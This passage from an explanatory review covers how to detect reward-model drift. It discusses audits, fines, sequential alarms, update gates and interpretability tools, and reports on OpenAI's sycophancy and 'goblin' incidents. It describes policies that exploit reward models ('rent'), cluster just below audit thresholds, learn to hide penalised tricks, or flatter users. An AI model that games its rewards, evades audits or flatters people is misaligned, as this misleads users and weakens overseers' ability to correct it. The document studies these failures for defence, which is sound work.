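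To compare the two forecasts, Wang, Zhang and colleagues made eight edited reward models that raised or lowered the reward for headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources in different combinations. A ninth, retrained with no intended change to these rewards, served as a placebo. They fixed every forecast before training six starting policies on each of the nine models, 54 runs in total. Two of the edits made responses so long that many hit the length limit, so they excluded both edits under a rule they had set in advance.

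For the other six edits, the covariance forecast explained 82% of the change in headers, list markers and length after 200 steps, compared with 50% for the price forecast. Nearly all of the difference came from length, where the covariance forecast explained 84% of the change and the price forecast explained 7%. For three real upgrades, in which a better reward model replaced the old one, the covariance forecast explained 66% of the change with κ carried over from the earlier runs.

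Developers can also use rent as the feature f and forecast whether an edit will widen the gap. Over steps 20 to 30, this forecast ranked the six edits almost perfectly by their effect on rent, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77, so the edits that had looked best were mostly the worst. The actual results at steps 25 and 200 also ranked the edits in nearly opposite orders, so testing each edit with a short training run would have led a developer to the same mistake as relying on the forecast.

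Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that the late increase in rent was larger in policies that had moved further from where they started. The policies moved furthest after edits that made headers less valuable. In a follow-up test, a cut in value again moved the policy further than an equal increase, but the gold score didn't fall with the extra distance, so distance is an incomplete explanation. The three real upgrades kept their order up to step 200, which is encouraging, but there were only three and none of them lowered the value of headers. All of these results come from a single policy design with 1.7 billion parameters.

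The method takes little enough compute to run before every update. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest sampling about 16 responses per request and scoring them with the old and new reward models. They also suggest repeating the calculation at later checkpoints, because the covariance changes as the policy changes. Developers still have to choose which features to examine, unless they use rent, which requires a gold score.

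### Auditing during training

If a trusted score is available for some responses, developers can use it during training as well as for measurement. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, a random share p of the policy's responses received a gold check. An unaudited response earned its usual score, z_p. An audited one earned

z_g − F · max(0, rent − τ)

where F sets the size of the fine and τ is a tolerance that 90% of the original policy's responses would have met. Suppose the reward model gives a response 3 and the gold score is 1. The rent is 2, and with a tolerance of 1 and F at 20, the response earns 1 − 20 = −19 instead of 3.

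A simple economic model of crime predicts that rare severe fines deter as well as frequent mild ones if the expected fine is the same. Wang, Du and colleagues tested this by keeping the expected fine, p × F, at 1, where p is the probability of a fine and F is its size. Training now used the gold score, so it was no longer an independent measure of quality. They instead had language models from another family compare the final responses with those of the starting policy.

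| Responses audited | Size of fine, F | Win rate against the starting policy | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 0.11 |
| All, gold score only | 0 | 75.7% | −0.26 |

Frequent audits with small fines did better than rare audits with enormous ones. The win rate rose by about four percentage points for each tenfold increase in the share of responses audited (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). One likely reason is that when fines are rare and enormous, a few fined responses dominate each update, which makes training noisy. Most of the gain came between audit rates of 2% and 5%, and there were only three runs per setting, so the best audit rate is still uncertain.

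The 2% row also shows a weakness of the capture index. Rare audits cut the index by half but barely improved the responses, with a gold score of 1.72 compared with 1.67 without audits. The index fell because the policy was getting less unearned score, so a team that trains against rent shouldn't treat a falling capture index as evidence of higher quality.

Audits can target suspicious responses instead of random ones. The researchers tested a rule that audited a response whenever the Qwen reward model scored it much higher than the Llama one did. This gave a win rate of 73.1%, the highest of any partial audit. But the rule audited 8.2% of responses instead of the intended 5%, because the two reward models disagreed more as the policy changed. Per audit, it was about as effective as random auditing.

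A targeted audit rule also gives the policy a threshold to stay under. Tax researchers look for this kind of avoidance by checking whether unusually many people report incomes just below a cut-off. Wang, Du and colleagues applied the same test and found 3.7% more responses than expected just below the audit threshold, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The 95% interval for the difference is −0.2% to 7.6%, so the difference may be due to chance. If the effect is real, it was small and didn't let the policy avoid audits overall.

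### How far to trust the gold score

All of these measures depend on the gold score being correct. The two gold models in this study agreed with each other on 91.4% of a set of test pairs, and two judges from an unrelated family agreed with the gold score on about 85% to 86% of them. Claude Haiku 5.5, from a fifth family, agreed with the gold score on 87% of the pairs it decided, or about 79% if its abstentions count as half an agreement. These results are reasonable support for comparing training methods but weaker support for claims about a single response, and none of the judges was human.

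Errors that the gold score shares with the reward model are a more serious problem because they don't show up as rent, just as errors shared by an ensemble's members don't show up as disagreement. For example, if the robot's inspector never opens the cupboard, the capture index can stay at 0 while the cupboard fills with clutter.

The experiments are also easier than real work because gold scores take almost no effort to obtain. If developers could score every response with a judge they fully trusted, they would train on that judge, as in the last row of the table. In practice, a trusted score usually requires a person to check the response carefully, so developers have few such scores, and chance can produce an apparent gap or hide a real one.

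### Setting an alarm

Suppose the robot's engineers test every night whether its failure rate has risen, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 nights is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The engineers would soon start to ignore the alarms.

A sequential test lets the robot's makers check for a rise in failures as often as they like. It works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose the robot failed 10% of its inspected jobs in its first week. The makers start with a stake of 1, double it after each failure and multiply it by 8/9 after each success. If the failure rate is still 10%, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average. If they sound the alarm only when the stake reaches 20, Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm to 1/20,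 or 5%, however many times they check.

If the failure rate rises to 20%, the stake typically takes about 67 jobs to reach 20. If it rises to 40%, the stake takes about 15. The stake shrinks while the robot is doing well, so if the rise to 20% comes after 100 jobs at the old rate, detection takes about 150 further jobs instead of 67. The makers can avoid this delay by restarting the test at every update, but they must then divide the 5% false-alarm probability among the restarts.

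Richter, He and colleagues (2024) apply this kind of test to language models in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. They send the same stream of requests to a fixed baseline model and the current one, and another program scores both responses for a behaviour such as toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier scores how to place the next bet. The auditor chooses a tolerance ε for how much change to accept, and each bet's payoff is divided by exp(ε) so that small differences no longer make the stake grow.

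The test was evaluated on three open models fine-tuned to remove their safety training, using ten checkpoints of each. For Llama 3, one of these models, it detected even the checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80% of trials with up to 2,000 responses, and it needed only hundreds of responses to detect larger changes. When nothing had changed, it gave false alarms less than 5% of the time. However, the test detects any change in the distribution of scores, so it would also flag a model that had become less toxic.

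As with reward distances, the baseline has to stay fixed, or many small declines can add up unnoticed. Medical regulators call this "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated a manufacturer that keeps submitting modified software, where each version can be at most slightly worse than an earlier one. Under simple approval rules, performance often deteriorated gradually. Standard corrections for repeated tests don't fully solve the problem for a learning system. They assume that the data distribution stays the same, as *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out, but an updated policy produces new kinds of output.

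### How many audits are enough

Suppose the inspector checks n randomly chosen jobs after an update and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of this happening is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which that chance falls to 5%, which is approximately

q = ln(1 / 0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

So 300 clean audits show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. They don't show that it's zero.

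That bound covers a single update. If the makers want 95% confidence that all the bounds hold over 100 updates, they can give each update a hundredth of the 0.05 error allowance, or 0.0005. Each bound then becomes ln(2,000)/n, or about 7.6/n.

| Clean audits after an update | Upper bound for one update alone | Upper bound with the allowance split over 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 7.3% |
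| 300 | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.25% |

The bound becomes only about 2.5 times wider, because it depends on the logarithm of the allowance. The main burden is repeating the audits, since keeping the bound at 1% takes about 760 clean audits per update, or 76,000 over 100 updates. If the makers don't know how many updates there will be, they can give update number t an allowance of 0.05 / [t(t + 1)]. These allowances never add up to more than 0.05, but by the hundredth update, 300 clean audits give a looser bound of about 4%.

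The calculation assumes that the inspector recognises every failure. If the inspector misses half of them, the bounds roughly double. The calculation also applies only to the current robot, so audits from before the last update don't count towards n.

An alarm and a gate also differ when evidence is lacking. If the makers do few audits, an alarm stays silent and the update goes ahead, whereas a gate blocks the update until there is enough evidence for it. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) describes a gate for systems that modify themselves. The gate divides an error budget over all future tests to limit the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement, but it also rejects some good changes as a result.

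Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, use a looser standard that limits the expected proportion of accepted updates that are unacceptably worse. Under their default rule, with a limit of 10% and 100 planned updates, the first update is accepted only if the stake in a test like the robot's reaches 1,000. After nine acceptances, the requirement falls to 100, because a single mistake then changes the proportion less. They tested the method on AI agents that revise their own prompts and tools, not on reward models. On average, 45.59% of accepted updates were actually worse when the gate accepted any update with a higher validation score, compared with 2.78% under the new gate.

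### How correction can wear out an alarm

Those harmful updates got through partly by chance and partly because the gate kept reusing the same validation cases. The process that produced each new version already had access to earlier versions' results on those cases. Gao, Qi and Cui therefore require more evidence when cases are reused, although their guarantee depends on choosing a large enough correction for this reuse.

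Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have argued more generally that correcting a system against an alarm can make the alarm less reliable. Suppose 20 of 100 versions of a robot are bad, and the alarm detects 18 of them. Of the 82 versions that pass, two are bad, or 2.4%. The makers then retrain the 18 detected versions until the alarm stops. If half of them become good and half stay bad in a way the alarm can't detect, all 100 versions now pass and 11 of them are bad. Retraining was worth doing because it nearly halved the number of bad robots, but a version that passes now has an 11% chance of being bad, up from 2.4%.

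How fast this happens depends on how easily training hides a fault compared with repairing it. The excess of responses just below the audit threshold, if real, would be a mild case. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a policy penalised for a detected trick learned to hide it. The makers can slow the process by keeping some checks out of training and by looking for the cause of an alarm before they retrain. If they find that the reward model overrates bare floors, they can fix that, then use the checks they kept out of training to see whether the robot has improved.

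### Measuring changes in the output

Gold scores and inspections are expensive, so it is tempting to monitor how much a system's outputs have changed instead. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, combine four such measures in a Goal Drift Index:

GDI = 0.38 · semantic + 0.12 · lexical + 0.21 · structural + 0.29 · distributional

The semantic part is the distance between numerical representations of the original and current responses. The lexical part compares how often each word appears, and the structural part compares features such as length and lists. The distributional part measures how far the whole collection of recent responses has moved. In the experiments, an index above 0.44 counted as a warning.

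Suppose a language model starts giving the same advice in long bulleted lists. The structural part of the index might be 1, the lexical and distributional parts 0.5 each, and the semantic part 0.1. The index is then about 0.45, enough for a warning, although the model's goal hasn't changed. But if the robot's evening report changes from "the toys are on the shelves" to "the toys are in the cupboard", the index could be very low because the structure and most of the words stay the same, even though this is the change the robot's makers care about most.

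In the experiments on 189 tasks, a language model repeatedly revised its answers in response to feedback on earlier ones. On coding tasks, its quality score rose by 18.3% while the index averaged 0.32. The results show that the index, like a distance between two reward models, can't separate improvement from drift. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that it measures distance from a baseline that may itself be misaligned. They ran no comparison without the safeguards, and they report the same 173 of 189 tasks as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another, so their results need checking before anyone relies on the threshold.

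A change in the surroundings can also change what a system does. Lee and Shim (2025), in *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures*, detect changes in how the environment responds to actions by counting the insertions, deletions and swaps needed to turn one sequence of visited states into another. If someone moved the shelves to another room, the robot's route would change just as it would if the robot had acquired a new destination. Such measures are useful mainly for helping the makers decide when to give both versions the same facts and compare their plans.

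### Two cases at OpenAI

Developers seldom publish detailed accounts of rewards that went wrong in deployed systems, but OpenAI has published two. One of them, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), concerns an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

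The update included several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, such as an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This is an early assessment, and OpenAI gives no measurements of each change's separate effect.

OpenAI released the model because offline evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery. The user trial was a poor test for flattery because it relied partly on the same kind of approval as the new reward. If people tend to approve of flattery, the reward and the trial results will both improve as flattery increases, and a capture index based on the two would stay low. The expert testers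 were a more useful check because they were judging something else. OpenAI has since committed to testing for flattery and to blocking releases based on judgements like theirs, even when the numbers look good.

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a less serious fault but traces it much further. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's responses 175% more often. The increase didn't look alarming, and no evaluation had flagged it. After GPT-5.4, investigators noticed that the word was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions.

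They then compared training outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for outputs containing either word. This comparison is close to the covariance calculation described earlier, with the word as the feature f and the whole reward in place of Δr. They could have found the problem this way before training, but only if someone had thought to check for these words.

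The habit was rewarded under the Nerdy personality, but as mentions increased there, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without that personality. OpenAI also found many examples with these words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It describes a loop in which the reward makes the words more common, the model's outputs become training data, and the next model uses the words more readily.

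OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 although it never had the Nerdy setting. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to discourage these mentions. Anyone who checked only the current reward at that point would have found nothing wrong, because the fault was already in the data and the policy.

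## Measuring complexity and reading what is rewarded

OpenAI's investigators could trace the goblins because they had a word to search for. Developers who don't know what to look for could try to read the reward model directly, or at least notice when it's becoming too complicated to read. A complicated reward model might have many parameters, need a long description, depend on many features, or contain features whose effects depend on each other. Any of these kinds of complexity can increase while the others stay the same.

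### Parameters and description length

Counting parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, is easy but almost useless for detecting drift. Retraining changes their values but not their number, so the household robot's reward model has the same count in March and June. The count grows only if the makers switch to a larger network, which isn't a bad sign in itself. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger reward models were more resistant to overoptimisation.

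Description length is the number of bits it takes to write down what a function does. No program can find the shortest description in general, so testers must choose one format and keep to it. Suppose the makers describe the robot's scores for 256 jobs as rules plus exceptions. A rule takes 20 bits, and an exception takes 12, with 8 to identify the job and 4 for its score. If one rule and five exceptions reproduce the March scores, the length is 20 + 60 = 80 bits. If the June scores need three rules and fifteen exceptions, the length is 60 + 180 = 240 bits. The increase could mean the reward model has learned real exceptions in the owner's wishes or has memorised labelling mistakes. Checking the new rules on new jobs would help to tell which.

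The local learning coefficient, from a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory, depends on how precisely training has determined the network's weights, and it doesn't need a format. The nearby weight settings that raise the training loss by less than a small amount ε occupy a volume that shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε shrinks, where λ is the coefficient. If a network has two weights and the loss rises as w₁² + w₂², λ is 1. If w₂ doesn't affect the loss, λ is ½, although the network still has two parameters. A rising λ would therefore suggest that the reward model is using more of its capacity. The reward-model studies described below use other measures, so they provide no evidence of how λ behaves during drift.

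### Choosing the plainest equivalent reward

A reward can also have a long description for a harmless reason. In the toys example, doubling and potential shaping turned a simple reward for toys on the shelves into nine different numbers without changing any decision. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) removes such complications before anyone inspects the reward. The method searches the potential-shaped versions of a reward for the one that minimises a chosen measure. One option is the average of |r|, the absolute value of the reward, or of log(1 + |r|), which favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere. Another is the average change in reward between consecutive steps, which favours smooth rewards.

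The shaped copy of the toys reward has an average absolute score of 8.8. Removing the shaping leaves a reward of 2 for each move that ends with the toys on the shelves and 0 for every other move, which lowers the average to 0.67. An equivalent reward has an even lower average of 0.58. It gives about 1.05 when the toys stay on the shelves, −1.05 when they stay off them, and 0 when they move on or off. The logarithmic cost ranks these two rewards in the opposite order. Both rewards are easy to read, and Jenner and Gleave sensibly suggest showing people the best result under each of several costs.

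Jenner and Gleave tested the method on a grid of 100 squares. When they disguised a simple hand-written reward with shaping, even random shaping, the method recovered something close to the original. It did much less for rewards learned from synthetic comparisons or demonstrations, which still looked noisy. In a second task, where a car has to get up a hill, the learned rewards became considerably simpler, but some noise remained. Jenner and Gleave think this noise probably reflects the models' errors accurately.

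The makers could simplify every version of their reward model in this way and plot the complexity that remains. A rise would mean that the reward had become more complicated in a way shaping can't explain. Jenner and Gleave simplified finished models without tracking them through updates, so their results don't show whether the remaining complexity rises with drift. The method is also of little use for a reward model that scores complete responses, because shaping can then only add the same number to all the scores for a request.

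### Rules and principles that reproduce the scores

A more drastic approach replaces the reward model with a readable approximation and measures what the approximation misses. A decision tree, for example, sorts jobs with a series of yes-or-no questions and gives every job in a group the same score. The robot's makers might ask whether the toys are on the shelves and, if not, whether the floor is bare. The unexplained share is

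Var(r − tree's score) / Var(r)

Suppose a tree with these two questions leaves 5% unexplained in March. In June the March tree leaves 60% unexplained, but a new tree of the same size leaves 5%. The reward has changed a lot without getting more complicated. If the new tree left 20% instead, the reward model would probably have started to depend on something else, such as whether the cupboard door is shut. The makers have to use the same jobs both times, because a more varied set could raise the unexplained share without any change in the reward.

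Jenner and Gleave describe earlier work by Russell and Santos, who fitted a simple model to a reward function to estimate which features mattered. They point out that such a model usually isn't equivalent to the original and could leave out the part that matters. Suppose a reward model's scores for ordinary answers have a standard deviation of 1, and one answer in every 1,000 is invented and scores 4 points above the average. A set of rules that predicted every ordinary score exactly but missed the higher scores for invented answers would leave only 1.6% of the variance unexplained.

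Written principles may suit text better than a tree. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) starts from a set of comparisons and looks for a short list of principles that would reproduce them:

choose principles c, at most n of them, to maximise agreement( p_o, p_M(c) )

Here p_o stands for the original preferences, and p_M(c) for the preferences of a language model M that follows the principles. Agreement is the percentage of comparisons on which the two match. A language model generates candidate principles. The method then groups similar ones, selects one from each group, and tests those on the comparisons to determine which to keep.

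The paper defines this problem for a single set of preferences. Developers could solve it for each version of a reward model, using that version's choices as the preferences, and record how many principles are needed for, say, 90% agreement. If the number rose from five to twelve, the reward model would seem to be weighing more considerations. For the counts to be comparable, M has to stay the same and the principles have to be specific. A vague principle such as "Prefer the response that a thoughtful person would prefer" might score well for years, because all the complexity would be in M's interpretation of it.

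### Features that interact

A list of features with a price for each is only accurate if the prices add up. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, whose forecasts of reward-model edits used such prices for comparison, also checked whether they do. Wang, Zhang and colleagues took 18,537 responses and deleted the headers and bold text, the list markers, or both, leaving every other character in place. The average score fell by 0.174 standard deviations without headers and bold, by 0.028 without list markers, and by 0.485 without either. The separate losses add up to 0.202, so the joint loss is 2.4 times as large as the price list predicts. The difference is the interaction:

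−0.485 + 0.174 + 0.028 = −0.283

The same three numbers give the average score of each combination relative to a response with no formatting.

| Formatting left in the response | Score relative to none |
|---|---|
| List markers only | 0.311 |
| Headers and bold only | 0.457 |
| Both | 0.485 |

List markers raise the reward by 0.311 in an otherwise plain response but by only 0.028 in one that already has headers, so the two act as substitutes in the reward model. A developer who saw the 0.028 figure might decide that list markers weren't worth fixing and remove only the reward for headers. The policy could then earn most of the same reward with lists.

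To follow interactions over time, developers can repeat the deletions on the same responses with each new version of the reward model. If the interaction moves further from zero, a separate value for each feature describes the model less well, and auditing one feature at a time becomes less informative. The work grows quickly with the number of features, since 20 features form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The figures above describe one reward model at one stage, so they don't show whether interactions tend to grow with retraining. Interactions aren't always faults. The robot's owner, for example, doesn't mind it carrying glasses or moving fast but doesn't want it to do both at once, so an accurate reward model would include that interaction.

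### Scoring every possible word

All of these measures require someone to choose the features, rules or jobs. Researchers have also tried to find out what a reward model values without deciding in advance what to look for. In 2020, Michaud, Gleave and Russell applied general tools for interpreting neural networks to learned rewards. They mapped which parts of an input affected the score most, covered parts of the input, and wrote altered inputs by hand. They concluded that interpreting rewards might need quite different methods from interpreting policies. According to Jenner and Gleave, the tools were helpful but had significant limitations.

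Because a reward model can score any response, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or a piece of one. They tested ten of the leading open reward models, which were built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama language models and had vocabularies of about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

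Of two reward models from the same developer, the one built on Gemma gave its highest score to "LOVE" and the one built on Llama gave its highest to "freedom". The Gemma model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code. Both gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suggest that these words appeared mostly in rejected examples during training, so the models learned to penalise the words themselves.

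Some answers, such as "depends", scored well both when the question asked for the greatest thing and when it asked for the worst, so the two rankings weren't simply opposites. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. This effect was still significant in five of the ten models for "greatest" and in eight for "worst" after adjusting for how positive or negative each word was. People may well use positive words more often, but that can't explain why common words also scored higher as answers to the question about the worst thing.

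Developers could run this search on every version of a reward model and compare the top and bottom of the lists. They wouldn't need to collect responses or suspect a particular word first, so the search might have turned up "goblin" before anyone noticed the word in ChatGPT. However, the Nerdy reward scored whole responses, and a word that raises the score of a long answer may not stand out on its own. A complete search is also infeasible for longer answers. The larger vocabulary allows about 65 billion two-token answers, so for longer sequences the researchers used an optimisation method that looks for high and low scores without trying every sequence.

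### Values from before the reward training

The difference between "love" and "freedom" was systematic. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, repeated the search with 54 versions of the question and compared the rankings with a list of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. "Agency" words concern individual achievement, such as "success", and "communion" words concern relationships, such as "friends". On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models. The original language models already differed in the same direction before reward training.

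To see whether training removes the difference, the researchers trained reward models built on Llama and Gemma with the same 77,000 comparisons and settings. They saved a copy every 1,000 steps and repeated the search on each copy. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four copies, and then stayed roughly constant. In further runs, about 100,000 comparisons largely removed the gap. Reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000.

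This study comes closer than the others here to tracking what a reward model values over successive updates, although it follows training on a fixed dataset rather than repeated retraining on a policy's outputs. It also illustrates how an early attribution can survive, as in Byrnes's "Finders Keepers". Comparisons of ordinary responses presumably contain little evidence about whether love is better than freedom, so they provide little basis for changing the initial ranking. The narrowing gap doesn't show that either model was getting closer to the intended goal, because the study had no correct ranking to compare them with. A complexity measure might not detect the difference between the models, since preferring freedom needn't be more complicated than preferring love.

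The same paper gives a way to read off what changed between two language models when no reward model is available. If p is the probability of an answer under the old model and q its probability under the new one, the answer's score is

½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

The formula multiplies by the average probability because the logarithms alone would give a very high score to a nonsense word that rose from one in a billion to one in a million. In the earlier KL penalty example, the robot's use of the cupboard rose from 50% to 73%, so the cupboard scores 0.23 and the shelves score −0.24. To test the formula, Christian and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma to favour ten words about authority, and the formula recovered those words better than the alternatives they tried. If applied to two nightly copies of a policy, the formula would show which answers had become more likely, but not whether the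 cause was the reward model, the fine-tuning data or something else.

### Looking inside the network

A search over answers shows what scores well but not why. Some researchers look for the reasons in the network's internal activity, the thousands of numbers it computes while processing a response. Individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning, so researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one idea.

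Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build these features into the reward model. They train the autoencoder on 50 million passages of ordinary text, attach it halfway up a Llama language model, discard the upper half, and calculate the reward as a weighted sum:

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

where z_i is the strength of feature i and w_i its weight. In the version built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, M is about 65,000, and at most 192 features are active for any response. GPT-4o wrote a label for each feature after seeing passages that activated it. A feature labelled as harmful actions and advice has a negative weight, for example, and one labelled as ethical considerations has a positive weight.

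In one test, the researchers multiplied the weight of the feature most closely associated with safety. Scores for good responses to safety-related requests rose clearly, while other scores barely moved. The design didn't seem to reduce accuracy. The best version scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2, compared with 68.4% when random starting weights replaced the trained autoencoder and 71.8% for a conventional reward model nearly twice the size. Benchmark scores don't reliably predict what happens when a policy trains against a reward model.

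The labels may be misleading. One passage that activated the "ethical considerations" feature was a stock closing line inviting the user to ask further questions. If the feature often responds to such lines, a policy could collect part of the reward for ethics by ending politely. A label can also go out of date. Zhang and colleagues freeze the autoencoder while they train the layers beneath it, so the input to each feature changes. They labelled the features after training, which avoids the problem for the finished model, but another round of retraining could change what a feature responds to while its weight and label stay the same. Anyone tracking the weights across versions would therefore have to recheck the passages that activate each feature.

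*SAFER* (2025) uses the same kind of features to examine an existing reward model. It compares the model's internal activity on chosen and rejected responses from a safety dataset and keeps the features rated most relevant to safety. To test whether these features matter to the reward model's judgements, it uses them to choose which training comparisons to corrupt or remove.

Tests of this kind are necessary because a feature or component can contribute to a score without being responsible for it. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a set of software tools for studying reward models, measures both contribution and causal effect. A typical reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of its final internal activity, which is the sum of the outputs of the network's components, so the score divides exactly into one contribution per component. To measure a component's causal effect, the tools replace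 its output on one response with its output on another and record how the score changes.

Nadaf compared the two measures on about 695 pairs of responses for each of two 8-billion-parameter reward models. If the measures agreed, the components with the largest contributions would also cause the largest changes, and the rank correlation would be near 1. The average correlations were −0.256 and −0.027. One plausible reason is redundancy. Suppose one component adds 3 points, and a later component adds the same 3 points whenever the earlier output is missing. The earlier component has a contribution of 3, but removing it changes nothing. List markers and headers behave similarly.

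These results come from a single author's preprint on two models. One model combines 19 scores with weights that vary by request, but the tools treat them as a single average by default, so its figure is harder to interpret. Still, a report on the largest contributions in each nightly version could easily point engineers to the wrong part of the network. They should test a part by changing it and seeing whether the score moves.

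### Does growing complexity signal drift?

Byrnes expects an agent's desires to end up too complicated to check. If so, a learned reward that keeps getting more complicated might be a sign of drift. This would be a convenient alarm, because the makers could measure complexity without knowing the intended goal.

The argument assumes that the intended goal is simple, but the household robot's goal probably isn't. The owner wants toys on the shelves, but not the ship she is still building or the puzzle she means to finish tomorrow, and she doesn't want anything moved while the baby is asleep. A reward model that learns all this will need more rules and more interactions, so every measure of its complexity might rise while its regret falls.

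The argument also assumes that a function gets more complicated as it moves away from the goal, but the worst mistake in the toys example is simpler than the goal. "Reward bare floors" is one rule and takes 20 bits in the format above, while the owner's real wishes take at least four rules and 80 bits. A reward model that drifted from her wishes to bare floors would get shorter and easier to read, so a complexity alarm would register this drift as an improvement. Similarly, Byrnes doubts early stopping because the right goal needn't be the simplest one.

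One version of the argument is sound. If some of the owner's scores are random slips, a reward model that memorises them will need more and more exceptions, and those exceptions won't help it judge new jobs. The makers can check for this by plotting complexity beside the results of careful inspections. If the results improve as complexity grows, the reward model is probably learning real exceptions. If they don't, something is wrong with the data or the training.

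Growing complexity is also a problem even if drift has not happened. A reward model that has become much harder to describe may still be as good as ever, but people are less likely to notice if it goes wrong later, because a person can check three rules by hand but not 300.

### Many assessments and one short formula

Some complexity is unavoidable if the owner's wishes are complex, but designers have some choice about where it goes. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes suggests a two-layer design. The update rule edits perhaps dozens of "assessment functions" instead of editing the agent's desires directly. Each function learns from experience to predict one thing about a plan, and a short, readable formula combines the predictions into a measure of how desirable the plan is.

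Byrnes thinks some parts of the brain learn to predict, for example, whether a plan will lead to eating a lot of food, and an older, simpler part adds points for this when the animal is hungry and subtracts them when it is full. In his view, the animal doesn't need to learn by trial and error that eating when full is unpleasant, because the scoring changes at once when the animal becomes full.

Suppose the robot estimates three probabilities for each plan: that the owner can find her things afterwards (F), that the floor is clear (C) and that something breaks (B). The formula is

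score = 10F + 2C − 50B

For the shelves, the assessments are 0.9, 1 and 0.01, so the score is 9 + 2 − 0.5 = 10.5. For the cupboard, F is only 0.2, so the score is 3.5. Anyone can see from these numbers why the robot prefers the shelves. If the owner decides she cares more about clear floors, she can change the 2, and the robot's plans will change immediately, without retraining. Byrnes compares this to a steering wheel, which has to turn the car as soon as the driver moves it.

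The obvious objection is that the formula is readable only because the difficult part is now in the assessments, and Byrnes acknowledges that the complexity goes there. Suppose the robot learns F from how rarely the owner complains, and she seldom complains about the cupboard because she has given up looking for things. F for the cupboard rises from 0.2 to 0.95, its score rises to 11, and the robot starts using the cupboard, even though the formula hasn't changed. A robot that searches through many plans will also tend to find those that are assessed too favourably, just as a policy finds the outputs that a reward model overrates.

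Even so, moving the complexity can make checking easier. Nobody can observe whether "desirability 10.5" was correct, but the makers can ask the owner to fetch a toy and see whether she finds it. The formula also shows how much each mistake matters. If every assessment is within 0.05 of the truth, a score can be wrong by at most 0.05 × (10 + 2 + 50) = 3.1. The shelves score 7 higher than the cupboard, so errors of that size can't reverse the choice. Most of the 3.1 comes from the weight of 50 on breakages, so the makers should check that assessment most carefully.

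These advantages depend on having assessments with observable outcomes and on not leaving out anything important. Byrnes admits that he has no particularly good plan for choosing or training the assessments. Zhang and colleagues' reward model is also a plain weighted sum of learned features, but it has about 65,000 of them instead of a few dozen, and training produced them before anyone decided what they meant. The makers can test the claim "the owner can find her things", but they have no outcome to compare with a feature labelled "ethical considerations".

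The design also weakens one of the checks on the value function. In the standard setup, the reward comes from outside the agent, so a wrong belief eventually produces a prediction error. In Byrnes's version, the reward depends partly on the assessments. In his example, the reward for a plan to eat a salty cracker depends on a learned prediction that the cracker contains salt and on information from the body that it needs salt. He sees this as a reasonable compromise, because an agent needs many reward signals every second and real feedback from people is rare and expensive. But if the robot wrongly believes that the owner can find her things in the cupboard, the belief raises both the reward and the value function's prediction of it. The prediction errors could then look normal, and someone would have to look for a toy in the cupboard to discover the mistake.

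## When verification is possible

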